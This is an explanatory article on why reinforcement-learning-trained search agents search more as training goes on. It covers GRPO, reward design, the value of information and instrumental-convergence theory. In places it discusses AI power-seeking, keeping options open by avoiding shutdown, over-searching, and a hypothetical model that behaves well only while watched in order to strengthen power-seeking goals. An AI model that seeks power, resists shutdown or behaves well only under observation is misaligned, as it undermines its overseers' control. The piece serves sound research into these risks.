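# Growth in searching when research agents are trained with reinforcement learning

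## How search agents are trained and what is counted

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly reasoning, calling a search or browsing tool, and reading the results until it settles on an answer. The "deep research" products from OpenAI, Google and other companies are search agents. Since early 2025, many developers have trained search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The number of searches per question often rises during this training.

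In *Search-R1*, an early experiment, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave a search engine to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it for 500 steps. For the first 100 steps the model mainly learned to stop writing filler, and its responses got shorter. After that it searched more and more, and its scores rose. It could take only four actions per question. Five months later, in *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) allowed a larger model 128 turns, and by training step 200 it was making up to about 40 tool calls on a question.

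In both runs, the reward depended only on the final answer, and the agents earned nothing extra for searching. They could be searching more simply because hard questions require it, or the training could be producing a general habit of collecting more than the task needs. Such a habit would interest people who work on AI safety because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as information and resources. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the training works and exactly what researchers count.

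### One rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including all its tool calls. In one that Jin and colleagues print in full, the model has to identify the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious and then find the city and state where she was born.

The model first writes that it needs to identify the singer. It then writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between two search markers. When the program running the model detects the closing marker, it stops the model, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top passages into the text. The model then continues writing. Because the passages mention Britney Spears, it writes that it needs her birthplace, searches for that, and gets back a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi.

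At this point it has the answer, but it searches a third time, for the location of McComb, and reads that McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi, before answering. Jin and colleagues describe this third search as self-verification. It also fits the usual definition of over-searching, which is searching when the model could already answer the question or had found enough evidence. For comparison, they trained the same base model with reinforcement learning but no search engine. That model guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

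The model only writes text in this process. The RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* explains that the model learns to write calls in the right format and to expect results in its context, but never "connects" to anything. A rollout ends when the model writes an answer or runs out of allowed actions.

### Scoring the answer

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Developers compute the reward in a few ways.

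Jin and colleagues used exact match, which gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but a correct answer gets 0 if it is worded differently, as "McComb, MS" would if the reference answer were "McComb, Mississippi".

Word-overlap F1 is less strict because it gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the correct answer "McComb, MS" matches one word of two, so P, R and F1 are all 0.5. The wrong answer "Jackson, Mississippi" also scores 0.5. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, point to the same fault and replace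 F1 with a judge, a second language model that is given the question, the reference and the answer, and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. The judge can be an inexpensive model. Theirs agreed with a stronger model about 98% of the time, and agents trained on its judgments did much better than agents trained on F1.

Many projects add another term to the outcome reward, usually a small bonus for well-formed output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, tabulate the rewards of fifteen training projects from 2025. Six score the outcome alone, and only two include a term for whether retrieval was necessary. So in most of these projects, the developers neither rewarded nor penalized searches.

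Some training rewards directly encourage tool calls. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) adds a bonus for tool calls to any rollout whose answer earned some credit. The bonus is 0.5% of the answer's score per call, up to 15% at 30 calls. If tool use rises under a reward like this, the bonus may be part of the reason.

### From scores to a changed model

The most common training method in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts, and each one gets a reward r. The method then computes an advantage for every rollout:

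A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model tries the perfume question five times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct rollouts and less likely to produce that of the wrong ones, with limits on how much the model can change in one update.

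The advantage belongs to the rollout as a whole. Under GRPO the unneeded search for McComb's location would get the same push as the two searches that found the answer, because the method has no separate score for each step. (Jin and colleagues mostly used an older method, PPO, which trains an additional model to predict the reward. GRPO does without that model and uses the group average in its place.)

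If the rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore try to choose questions the model gets right some of the time. Wan and colleagues had their model attempt each candidate question 256 times. From their harder source they kept only the questions with a success rate between 2.5% and 10%.

A rollout contains both text that the model wrote and text that the search engine returned. An ordinary update would train the model on both, so it would also learn to reproduce Wikipedia passages, which has little to do with searching well. Developers therefore mask the retrieved text, which keeps it in the context for the model to read but excludes it from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model both ways, and it averaged 0.431 in exact match over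 seven question sets with masking and 0.343 without.

### Where the results come from

Jin and colleagues trained their agent on a fixed local collection, a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, with a retrieval program that returned three passages per query. Such a collection costs almost nothing to query, and the same query returns the same passages every time, but the agent can find only what was on Wikipedia in 2018.

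A simulated engine is another language model that writes plausible search results. One such system, ZeroSearch, adds noise to its results on a schedule to imitate the real web. Li and colleagues report that it cuts spending on search by orders of magnitude without hurting answer quality, though the quality finding may not hold beyond the tests its developers used. In Wan and colleagues' evaluation on ten benchmarks, the ZeroSearch agent averaged about 19% correct and the Search-R1 agent about 51%, but the two agents differ in more than the engine used to train them.

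In live search, the agent queries a commercial search engine that covers the current web. Providers charge by the query and limit how many queries a customer can send per second. A training run like that of Jin and colleagues has 500 steps of 512 rollouts, or 256,000 rollouts in total. At three searches per rollout, it would send about 770,000 queries. To save money and stay within the limits, teams can cache results and reuse them when a query is repeated, but the agent may then see outdated pages.

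Live search results are also noisy. Nong and colleagues trained on an engine that could return quite different pages for two queries with nearly the same meaning. An agent could have the right idea but find nothing because it used the wrong alias for a person, and each rephrased query then adds to the count. Counts from live search and from a clean local collection therefore do not measure quite the same thing, even on the same question.

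### What the papers count

The quantities that researchers report have overlapping names:

- A query is one string of words that goes to a search engine.
- A search round is one turn in which the agent searches. It may contain several queries.
- A page visit opens one page so that the agent can read more than the snippet.
- A tool call is any single use of a tool, including page visits and code runs.
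- A turn is one stretch of the model's writing that ends in tool use or an answer.

*Lost in the Maze* (2025) equates a turn with a tool call, so its budget of tool calls also limits turns. Wan and colleagues count turns in the same way, but their search tool accepts a list of queries in one call. When they added harder questions to the training data, their agent began to write many more queries in fewer search calls, so whether searching rose or fell in that run depends on which of the two is counted.

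Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open models on 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of documents, with the same tools for all and a limit of 128 turns. Their counts per question were:

| Agent | Searches, median | Searches, mean | Queries per search turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 | 28 | 1.00 |
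| Kimi K2.6 | 22 | 27 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 29 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19 | 22 | 1.74 |
| GLM 5.1 | 14 | 20 | 1.87 |

On average, gpt-oss-120b sends 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but takes 3.0 times as many search turns (31.8 against 10.6). Most of the difference in turns comes from GLM 5.1 sending several queries in a single turn. Counting turns as searches would therefore make the gap between the two models look nearly twice as large as it is.

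Means, maxima and permitted limits are also easy to confuse. In its announcement of K2 Thinking, Kimi, the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, advertised a maximum of 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. The footnotes give a limit of 300 steps on search tasks, and the announcement's worked example, a doctoral-level mathematics problem, took 23 calls. The later Kimi K2.6 has a median of 22 searches in the table above. Closely related models can therefore have an advertised maximum of 300 and a typical count of 22, though this comparison is rough because the tasks and units differ.

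A limit also affects the curve below it. Jin and colleagues' agent had a budget of four actions, so it could never have reached ten searches. When searching levels off close to the limit, nobody can tell from the curve where it would have stopped without one.

### From human feedback to outcome rewards

Developers trained models to browse long before they used outcome rewards to do so. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT learned to use a text-based browser by imitating people, and then from people's judgements of which of two answers was better. Such feedback is slow and expensive to collect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes what most developers did next. Some used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples. Toolformer learned from text with inserted tool calls, and Self-RAG learned to mark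 the points where it needed new evidence. Others left the model unchanged and wrote the procedure into the prompt. PlanRAG and MetaRAG, both from 2024, loop through searching, drafting an answer and checking the draft. In these systems a person had designed the search behaviour or supplied examples of it.

The current method grew out of training models to solve mathematical problems, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that rewarding correct answers could by itself produce long, self-checking reasoning. Search-R1 and several similar projects added a search engine within a couple of months, but at first they kept rollouts short. Gao and colleagues argued that limits of ten turns or fewer held agents back, and raised the limit to 32 turns for their small models and 128 for their large one.

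By 2026, agents commonly made dozens of calls per question on hard benchmarks, as the counts of Liu and Zhu show. The LexiHorizon agent of October 2026 made even more, with a mean of 54.9 tool calls and a 95th percentile of 97. Those figures include page reading and code runs, so they are not directly comparable with the search counts above. The bonus for tool calls stops growing at 30, well below the agent's mean, so it probably doesn't fully explain the high number of calls.

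### Acquisitive tendency

An acquisitive tendency is a disposition to gather more information, access or resources than the task needs, and to keep doing so when gathering brings no reward. A count of searches does not show whether an agent searched more than the task needed, or whether it has a disposition to keep searching without reward.

Judging whether an agent searches more than a task needs requires an estimate of that need. In the second stage of their training, Gao and colleagues kept only questions that took at least five tool calls to solve, so an agent that searches more on these questions may be doing exactly what they require. The need also varies by question. Three searches were one more than the perfume question needed, but another question can need more than forty.

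A disposition should also be a property of the model, but the number of tool calls depends considerably on the software around it. Nong and colleagues trained two versions of their agent under the same reward. One kept all earlier search results in its context. For the other, the software deleted all but the five most recent results and left the model's own reasoning in place. The first version averaged 29.5 tool calls per question and the second 54.9. This is most likely because old results had been filling up the first version's context and getting in the way, not because the second was nearly twice as inclined to gather information.

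When the training reward depends only on the final answer, an extra search usually carries no penalty and sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. A model may then search persistently because it has learned only that searching tends to help on this sort of question, or because it has a broader disposition to gather things. The training curves could look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the situation by giving the model questions it can already answer, penalizing each search, or offering it something to acquire other than search results.

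## Why a reward for correct answers can increase searching

An outcome reward can increase searching even if it has no term for searches, because an agent that has read more is often more likely to answer correctly. Decision theorists have studied the general idea for about a century, under the name "value of information". Their results explain why an agent rewarded only for correct answers might search a great deal, and when it should stop.

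### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by collecting free information before it chooses. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners of the proof to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

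Suppose an agent has to name a town, and it gives McComb a probability of 0.6 and Houston 0.4. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without searching, it should answer McComb, which earns 0.6 on average. Now suppose it can run one search, which returns the right town 80% of the time and the other town 20%. It should then answer with whichever town the search returns. It will be right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8, so searching raises its average reward by 0.2.

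A search that named the right town only 55% of the time would not improve the agent's accuracy. Even if the search named Houston, McComb would still be more likely (0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, against 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22). The agent would therefore answer McComb whatever the search returned and be right 60% of the time, the same as without searching.

The general proof is short. Let u_ij be the utility of action j if hypothesis H_i is true, and let E_1, E_2, … be the possible results of looking. An agent that looks first can choose the best action separately for each result, so its expected utility is

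Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

An agent that does not look has to choose one action for all the results:

max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, so looking is at least as good as not looking. The two are equally good only if a single action is best, or tied for best, whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that judges tax regimes by total income. It can't do worse by choosing the best regime for each state than by choosing one regime for the whole country.

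The proof depends on several assumptions. "Free" means without any cost, including time and missed opportunities. Looking must not change the facts on which success depends. The agent must maximize expected utility, revise its probabilities by the standard rule when it learns something, and know in advance that it will do both. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists known cases where the result fails because these conditions do not hold. For instance, other people may respond to someone's information-gathering in ways that leave everyone worse off.

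Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only paperclips but would give some up to avoid information. A predictor that is never wrong has already given it 100 paperclips if it will later hand one over, and none otherwise. Once the agent knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip seems only to lose it one, so it will refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen this. If the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction and plans by working backwards from its last choice, it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid finding out, later hands over one more, and ends up with 9 instead of 0. This reason to avoid information doesn't apply to questions about a singer's birthplace, because the birthplace is the same whether or not anyone looks it up.

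Ahmed and Salow describe a case closer to what can go wrong in searching. An observer glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, the observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. If it points at an even number, two of the three possible positions are odd. A bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Anyone who looks first will therefore buy the losing bet every time, while someone who does not look will sensibly buy neither. The observer loses because they do not know exactly what evidence the glance has provided, whereas Good's proof assumes that an observer always does.

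The assumption that an agent can ignore what it has learned seems the least realistic one for language models. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious agent who judges each policy by its worst case over a range of probabilities. It shows that even when there is no penalty for getting information, the information can have negative value if the agent has to act on it, but never if the agent may disregard it. A language model continues from a context that contains the useless passage, and it may not be able to write as though the passage were absent. The crowded context that probably held back one version of Nong and colleagues' agent is a harm of this kind, even though the reward formula includes no penalty for it.

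Attitudes to risk matter less here because reinforcement learning pushes the average reward up, and a policy that maximizes an average is not averse to variation between outcomes. Ahmed and Salow show that some agents with that aversion would rather not learn a relevant fact, even if they gave up nothing to learn it, and several decision theorists regard such agents as rational.

### How many searches are worth making

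Suppose an agent has to fix its number of searches, n, before it starts. It already knows the answer to 40% of questions. On the rest, each search has a 30% chance of turning up the answer, regardless of how the earlier searches went. The agent therefore fails only if it did not know the answer and all n searches missed:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7^n

| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the last search | Score if each search costs 0.05 |
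|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | – | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.180 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.126 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.088 | 0.644 |
| 4 | 0.856 | 0.062 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 0.899 | 0.043 | 0.649 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.007 | 0.483 |

If there is no penalty for searching, the chance of a correct answer keeps rising with each search, so the best n is whatever limit the developer has set. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the best n is four, because a fifth search raises the chance of a correct answer by only 0.043. The best n is nine with a penalty of 0.01 and zero with a penalty of 0.2. The same agent, with the same reward for correct answers and no separate reward for searching, could therefore make no searches or a hundred, depending on the penalty and the limit.

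Real agents do not have to fix n in advance. If this one could tell when it had the answer, it could stop there. With a limit of ten searches, it would still be right 98.3% of the time but would average only about 1.9 searches per question. An agent that always used all ten would earn the same outcome reward, so training on that reward alone does not push it to stop sooner. Some over-searching is therefore unsurprising, even if the agent has no inclination to gather things.

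### What GRPO reinforces

A model's habits change during training because some of its rollouts earn more reward than others, not because it calculates the value of information and acts on the result. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a question. In four of them it searches three times, and three of those four attempts are correct. In the other four it searches once, and one attempt is correct.

Four of the eight rewards are 1 and four are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. The advantages add up to 3 − 1 = +2 for the rollouts with three searches and 1 − 3 = −2 for those with one search. The update therefore makes three searches more likely and one search less likely, even though the reward formula has no term for searching.

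The push toward more searching disappears when both groups are equally accurate. If two of the four rollouts in each group are correct, the advantages in each group sum to 0. They also sum to 0 if three of the four are correct, because the mean reward is then 0.75, and the three correct rollouts get about +0.58 each while the wrong one gets about −1.73. If the rollouts with one search are more accurate, the push reverses and searching falls.

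This holds on average over many questions, but luck matters a lot in a single group of eight. If both kinds of rollout have a 50% chance of success, they get the same number right only about 27% of the time. Otherwise, the update favors one kind by chance. These errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel.

Because every step in a rollout shares one advantage, training can reinforce extra searches that didn't help. If the rollouts with three searches were correct only because they began with a better query, the extra searches are still reinforced as much as that query. Training may also discourage long searches that were a reasonable response to a hard question, because an agent often searches for longer when it is lost, and so the longest rollouts may be disproportionately wrong.

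In the model with a 30% chance per search, the incentive to search more weakens as searching grows. Three searches beat one by 21 percentage points. Twelve beat ten by less than one point, and at that point about nine groups in ten would consist entirely of correct rollouts, which give GRPO no training signal. So even with no penalty for searching, when the ideal agent would use every search allowed, the number of searches could rise steeply during training and then level off well below the limit. Harder questions, which developers of search agents tend to select, would keep it rising for longer.

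### From useful searches to useful power

Instrumental convergence extends the reasoning about useful means far beyond searching. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasons that more computing power would help it play and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it would try to get both, and might break into computers or rob banks to do so. Such systems would also seek information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

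The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form. In the passage Thorstad quotes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Bostrom says that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Later work formalized parts of this argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. The reasoning is close to counting. If an agent can turn left to shutdown or right to three rooms, and each of the four places is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will turn right three times out of four.

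That result concerns optimal policies, but trained models are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that a weaker condition is enough. A decision-maker is "retargetable" if changing its target outcomes can change what it chooses. When more of the possible targets can be reached through one option than through another, it chooses that option for most targets, even if it is a poor optimizer.

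Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the argument to trained agents. Training narrows the goals an agent could learn, but it may leave several that fit equally well, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that experience perfectly. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

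They then consider a trained agent that meets a new situation and can either shut down or carry on. It can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. If shutting down is optimal for some goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward under that goal than any of these repeatable states. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a repeatable state makes carrying on optimal. Because both states are outside the training data, the swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original. With n repeatable states, each goal that favors shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favor carrying on, so carrying on is optimal for n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% when there are nine such states.

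The result needs strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, training must pick that goal uniformly from the compatible set, and the agent must give considerable weight to later rewards. It must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training. A search agent that gets an easier question than usual is hardly in such a situation, since it has the same tools and the same kind of task. For search agents, the CoinRun example seems more useful than the theorem. If nearly every training question needed a long search, searching until the evidence is sufficient and searching about thirty times may have earned almost the same reward.

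*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a stronger claim, that training would reinforce goals which motivate power-seeking. In the proposed mechanism, a capable model with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior, and the high rewards it earned would strengthen those goals. The argument concerns future systems with human-level general ability and goals of broad scope. It isn't needed to explain why a model that gets one question at a time learns to make a fourth search.

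### Objections and replies

Gallow's main objection is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it takes a lot of time and they would probably fail. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring advanced technology first would delay the delivery. Thorstad likewise distinguishes Bostrom's claim that certain things would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them.

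Gallow also tests the thesis formally, by supposing that we know nothing about an agent's desires and drawing them at random. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. With three or more actions, or several choices in a row, some biases appear. The agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, in many cases it is more likely to keep its current desires than to change them, and it favors choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, survival, technology or cognitive enhancement.

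One of Gallow's cases has nearly the same structure as a rollout. Each day, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize is its favorite one time in ten, so it will wait on day one nine times out of ten. A search agent can similarly answer now, which ends the rollout, or search and answer later. So even this critic's model gives some reason to expect searching from an agent we know nothing about. But searching also leaves more to chance, since the agent doesn't know what it will read, and this creates a bias towards answering now. Neither bias is a good guide to how an agent will behave after training has rewarded it for correct answers thousands of times. Gallow accepts that training a system for a task may well make it want to do that task, but sets the point aside to assess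 Bostrom's argument.

Other critics question the concepts. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and argues that existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of the thesis. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question how strongly an AI system would want power. It may want some power but not enough to take drastic action to get it, just as a state may want power without wanting to destroy every competitor.

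*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partially defends the thesis of instrumental convergence but argues that it often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A search agent choosing between another query and an answer has almost no such chance.

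Gallow is right that we can't infer that an agent will pursue something useful when pursuing it has large drawbacks. Under a pure outcome reward, though, searching doesn't lower the agent's reward until the agent reaches a limit or its context becomes cluttered, so we can fairly safely infer that it will search when searching is useful. We should therefore expect a lot of searching from almost any agent that training has made good at hard questions. For the same reason, frequent searching is little evidence of whether the agent would go to any trouble to acquire something.

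### Whether a search result is a resource

Omohundro counts information among the things that agents would seek, so the thesis at least partly covers searching. But search results differ from the resources that make the thesis worrying. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, names space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources. If one agent takes these, others have less. A search engine returns a copy of a passage, which everyone else can still read. The agent does use up the developer's money and its own allowance of queries.

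Search results usually don't last, either, because the software discards the context when the rollout ends. The agent therefore can't accumulate them from one question to the next, as the chess robot could accumulate money. A passage about McComb isn't power by Turner and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't help with many different goals. Each search also uses a turn, and its results take up limited room in the context, so thirty searches look more like using up resources than accumulating them.

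There are exceptions. A password found in a search could give an agent many further options, and an agent with permanent memory could keep what it finds. If an agent collected passwords it had no use for, that would be much better evidence of an acquisitive tendency than forty searches about a footballer.

Omohundro's account also includes a drive towards efficiency. A rational system would try to put its resources wherever they do the most good, so it would treat pointless searches that use up turns or context as waste. The theory behind instrumental convergence therefore does not straightforwardly predict over-searching, which may be a sign of poor optimization.

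### Five explanations and what they predict

At least five different things could make search counts rise during training.

The simplest explanation is that the questions are hard enough that more searching leads to more correct answers, and GRPO reinforces the behavior that produces them. On this account, the agent searches about as much as each question warrants.

Developers may also reward searching directly, as Nong and colleagues did with a bonus for tool calls. Some of the agent's searches are then due to the bonus.

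How the loss is computed may cause the rise in searching. Some ways of averaging over rollouts of different lengths favor long rollouts regardless of their accuracy, so the number of searches can gradually increase even when the task doesn't require more searching and the reward doesn't encourage it.

An agent that learned to search on questions that required it may keep searching out of habit on questions that don't. The CoinRun agent similarly trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, and it kept running to the end when the coin was moved. The habit would be specific to searching and to situations that resemble training.

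Finally, training may have produced a general acquisitive tendency. Such an agent would also gather unneeded files, permissions or computing time.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. In the "easier questions" column, experimenters give the finished agent questions it can already answer. For the next three columns, they train the finished agent further with the change in place. In the last column, they offer the finished agent something useless for its task.

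| Explanation | Easier questions | A price on each search | Search bonus removed | Loss corrected | Unneeded resources offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching fits the task | Searching falls at once | Falls to where another search is not worth its price | No change | No change | Agent leaves them |
| Searching earns a bonus | Stays high if easy questions also earned the bonus | Falls once the price exceeds the bonus | Falls | No change | Agent leaves them |
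| Artefact of the loss | Stays high | Falls if the price outweighs the artefact | No change | Stops rising, may fall slowly | Agent leaves them |
| Habit that outlasts its use | Stays high | Falls, perhaps slowly | No change | No change | Agent leaves them, unless taking them resembles searching |
| General acquisitive tendency | Stays high | Falls, but other gathering continues | No change | No change | Agent takes them |

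Penalizing searches does little by itself to distinguish the five explanations. Training against almost any behavior tends to reduce it, so all five predict that searching will fall. Changes in the agent's unpenalized behaviors are more informative. If an agent learned to search less but began opening every file it could reach, its behavior would be hard to explain as a habit of searching.

Testing the agent on easier questions can distinguish the first explanation from the others, but only if the agent can tell that the questions are easy. An agent may reasonably check a correct answer if it is unsure of it, and even an agent that is sure loses nothing by checking when searches carry no penalty. Experimenters can improve the test by also telling the trained agent, without retraining it, that each search now carries a penalty. An agent that searches because it helps should then stop searching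 on questions it can already answer, provided that it understands the penalty and training has taught it to care about such instructions.

Even if a bonus or a flawed loss caused the search count to rise, removing the bonus or correcting the loss may not bring the count back down. Once the agent has learned to search thirty times, a reward for correct answers alone does little to reduce that number, because it does not favor stopping promptly. Training a second agent from the start without the bonus, or with the corrected loss, avoids this problem. If its count rises just as far, the bonus or the flawed loss was not needed for the rise.

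## Training runs in which searching rose

Several teams published results in 2025 that show tool use rising with training. Jin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, who named their agents ASearcher, produced two of the clearest examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, trained models of two sizes on questions that take several searches to answer. *MiroThinker* (2025), by the MiroMind team, compares an agent after reinforcement learning with its counterpart after supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) gives figures for a finished agent that looks at hundreds of web pages per task. The set-ups differ in almost every respect (7B means 7 billion parameters):

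| Agent | Training questions | Search | Reward | Turn limit | Tool use reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Wikipedia, 2018 | Exact match | 4 | Rises |
| ReSearch, 7B and 32B | 19,938 from MuSiQue | Wikipedia, 2018 | F1, or 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format | – | Rises steadily |
| ASearcher, 7B and 14B | 35,000, selected for difficulty | Wikipedia, 2018 | F1 multiplied by a format score | 32 | Rises to about 6 queries |
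| ASearcher, 32B | 35,000, selected for difficulty | Live | Judge | 128 | Maximum rises to about 40 calls |
| MiroThinker, 30B | Synthetic and public questions | Live | Correctness, less a format penalty | 600 in tests | Higher than after fine-tuning |
| Kimi-Researcher | Tasks built to require tools | Live | Correctness, discounted for length | – | 23 steps on average |

### Two to six searches on Wikipedia

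Jin and colleagues plotted the number of "valid" searches, presumably those in the correct format, for a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Some of the early rise may therefore come from the model learning to write a call that the program recognizes. The prompt allowed unlimited searches, but the program stopped the model after four actions, and a malformed call counted as one of them.

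Responses also got longer after the first 100 steps, but this is only weak additional evidence that the agent's behavior changed, because the length includes the passages that the search engine returned. Each search can add up to 500 tokens (word fragments), so an agent that searches more has longer responses even if it writes no more itself.

After training, agents still make few searches per question. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) applied the Search-R1 method to several models and call formats, and the five trained agents averaged 1.7 to 2.1 search turns per question. Many HotpotQA questions combine facts from two articles, so they need about two searches.

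Jin and colleagues also varied how many passages each search returned. The agent's average exact-match score was 0.375 with one passage per query, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. An ideal agent would have done at least as well with five as with three, since it could have ignored the extra two. They suspect that irrelevant passages confuse the model when it answers and also teach it during training that retrieved text is often unhelpful. If so, the usefulness of search results affects how much the agent learns to rely on searching.

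Chen and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at both sizes, without recorded examples of searching to imitate. They went through the MuSiQue questions twice in batches of 256, or roughly 155 updates, and the average number of searches per rollout grew throughout. Their reward had no term for the number of searches.

Chen and colleagues excluded retrieved text when they measured response length, so they counted only what the model itself wrote. Response length generally increased, but the 32B models wrote less for the first 20 steps and began to write more only after about step 60. They suggest that the larger models knew more and at first wrote long answers from memory, then relied less on memory once the reward favored searching. If they are right, searching initially replaced writing, so the early growth in searches was not a side effect of longer output.

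One rollout from the 32B model shows how an ordinary failed query can add to the search count. The task is to identify the country of Martín Ramírez Pech's political party and name the winner of that country's 2018 presidential election. The model searches for the name and gets pages about a different Martín Ramírez, who died in 1963. It notes the mistake, adds "political party" to the query and concludes that the party is Mexican. A third search returns the winner, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Two searches might have been enough if the first query had worked, but the agent could not have predicted that it would fail.

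Gao and colleagues allowed their 7B and 14B agents up to 32 turns, and the number of queries rose to about six, more than earlier projects had reported. On seven standard question sets with the local Wikipedia collection, a judge marked 61.0% of the 7B agent's answers correct, compared with 55.4% for a Search-R1 agent of the same size. The two agents trained on different questions, so the longer searches may explain only part of the gap.

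These agents could also open pages to read more than the snippet. The 14B agent learned to do so late in training, but the 7B agent never learned to do it properly. Gao and colleagues suspect that the 7B model was too small to learn to summarize long pages. Neither searching nor opening pages was penalized, yet only searching grew in the smaller agent. This fits the idea that training reinforces whatever leads to correct answers. It is weak evidence against a general tendency to gather information, though, because an agent could have that tendency and still be unable to use the page-opening tool.

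### Dozens of calls on the live web

The 32B ASearcher agent began as QwQ-32B, which could already reason at length and use tools when prompted. The figure of about 40 calls at training step 200 is a maximum. Individual rollouts peaked at 70 calls, and the longest took dozens more than the shortest, so a typical rollout took fewer than 40. Even the peaks were far below the limit of 128, so the limit did not determine the final count, though Search-R1's limit may have determined its count.

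To keep the input short, the software showed the model only the latest 25,000 characters of its history, without its earlier reasoning. This may have added to the number of searches, because an agent that can no longer see an old result may have to look for it again.

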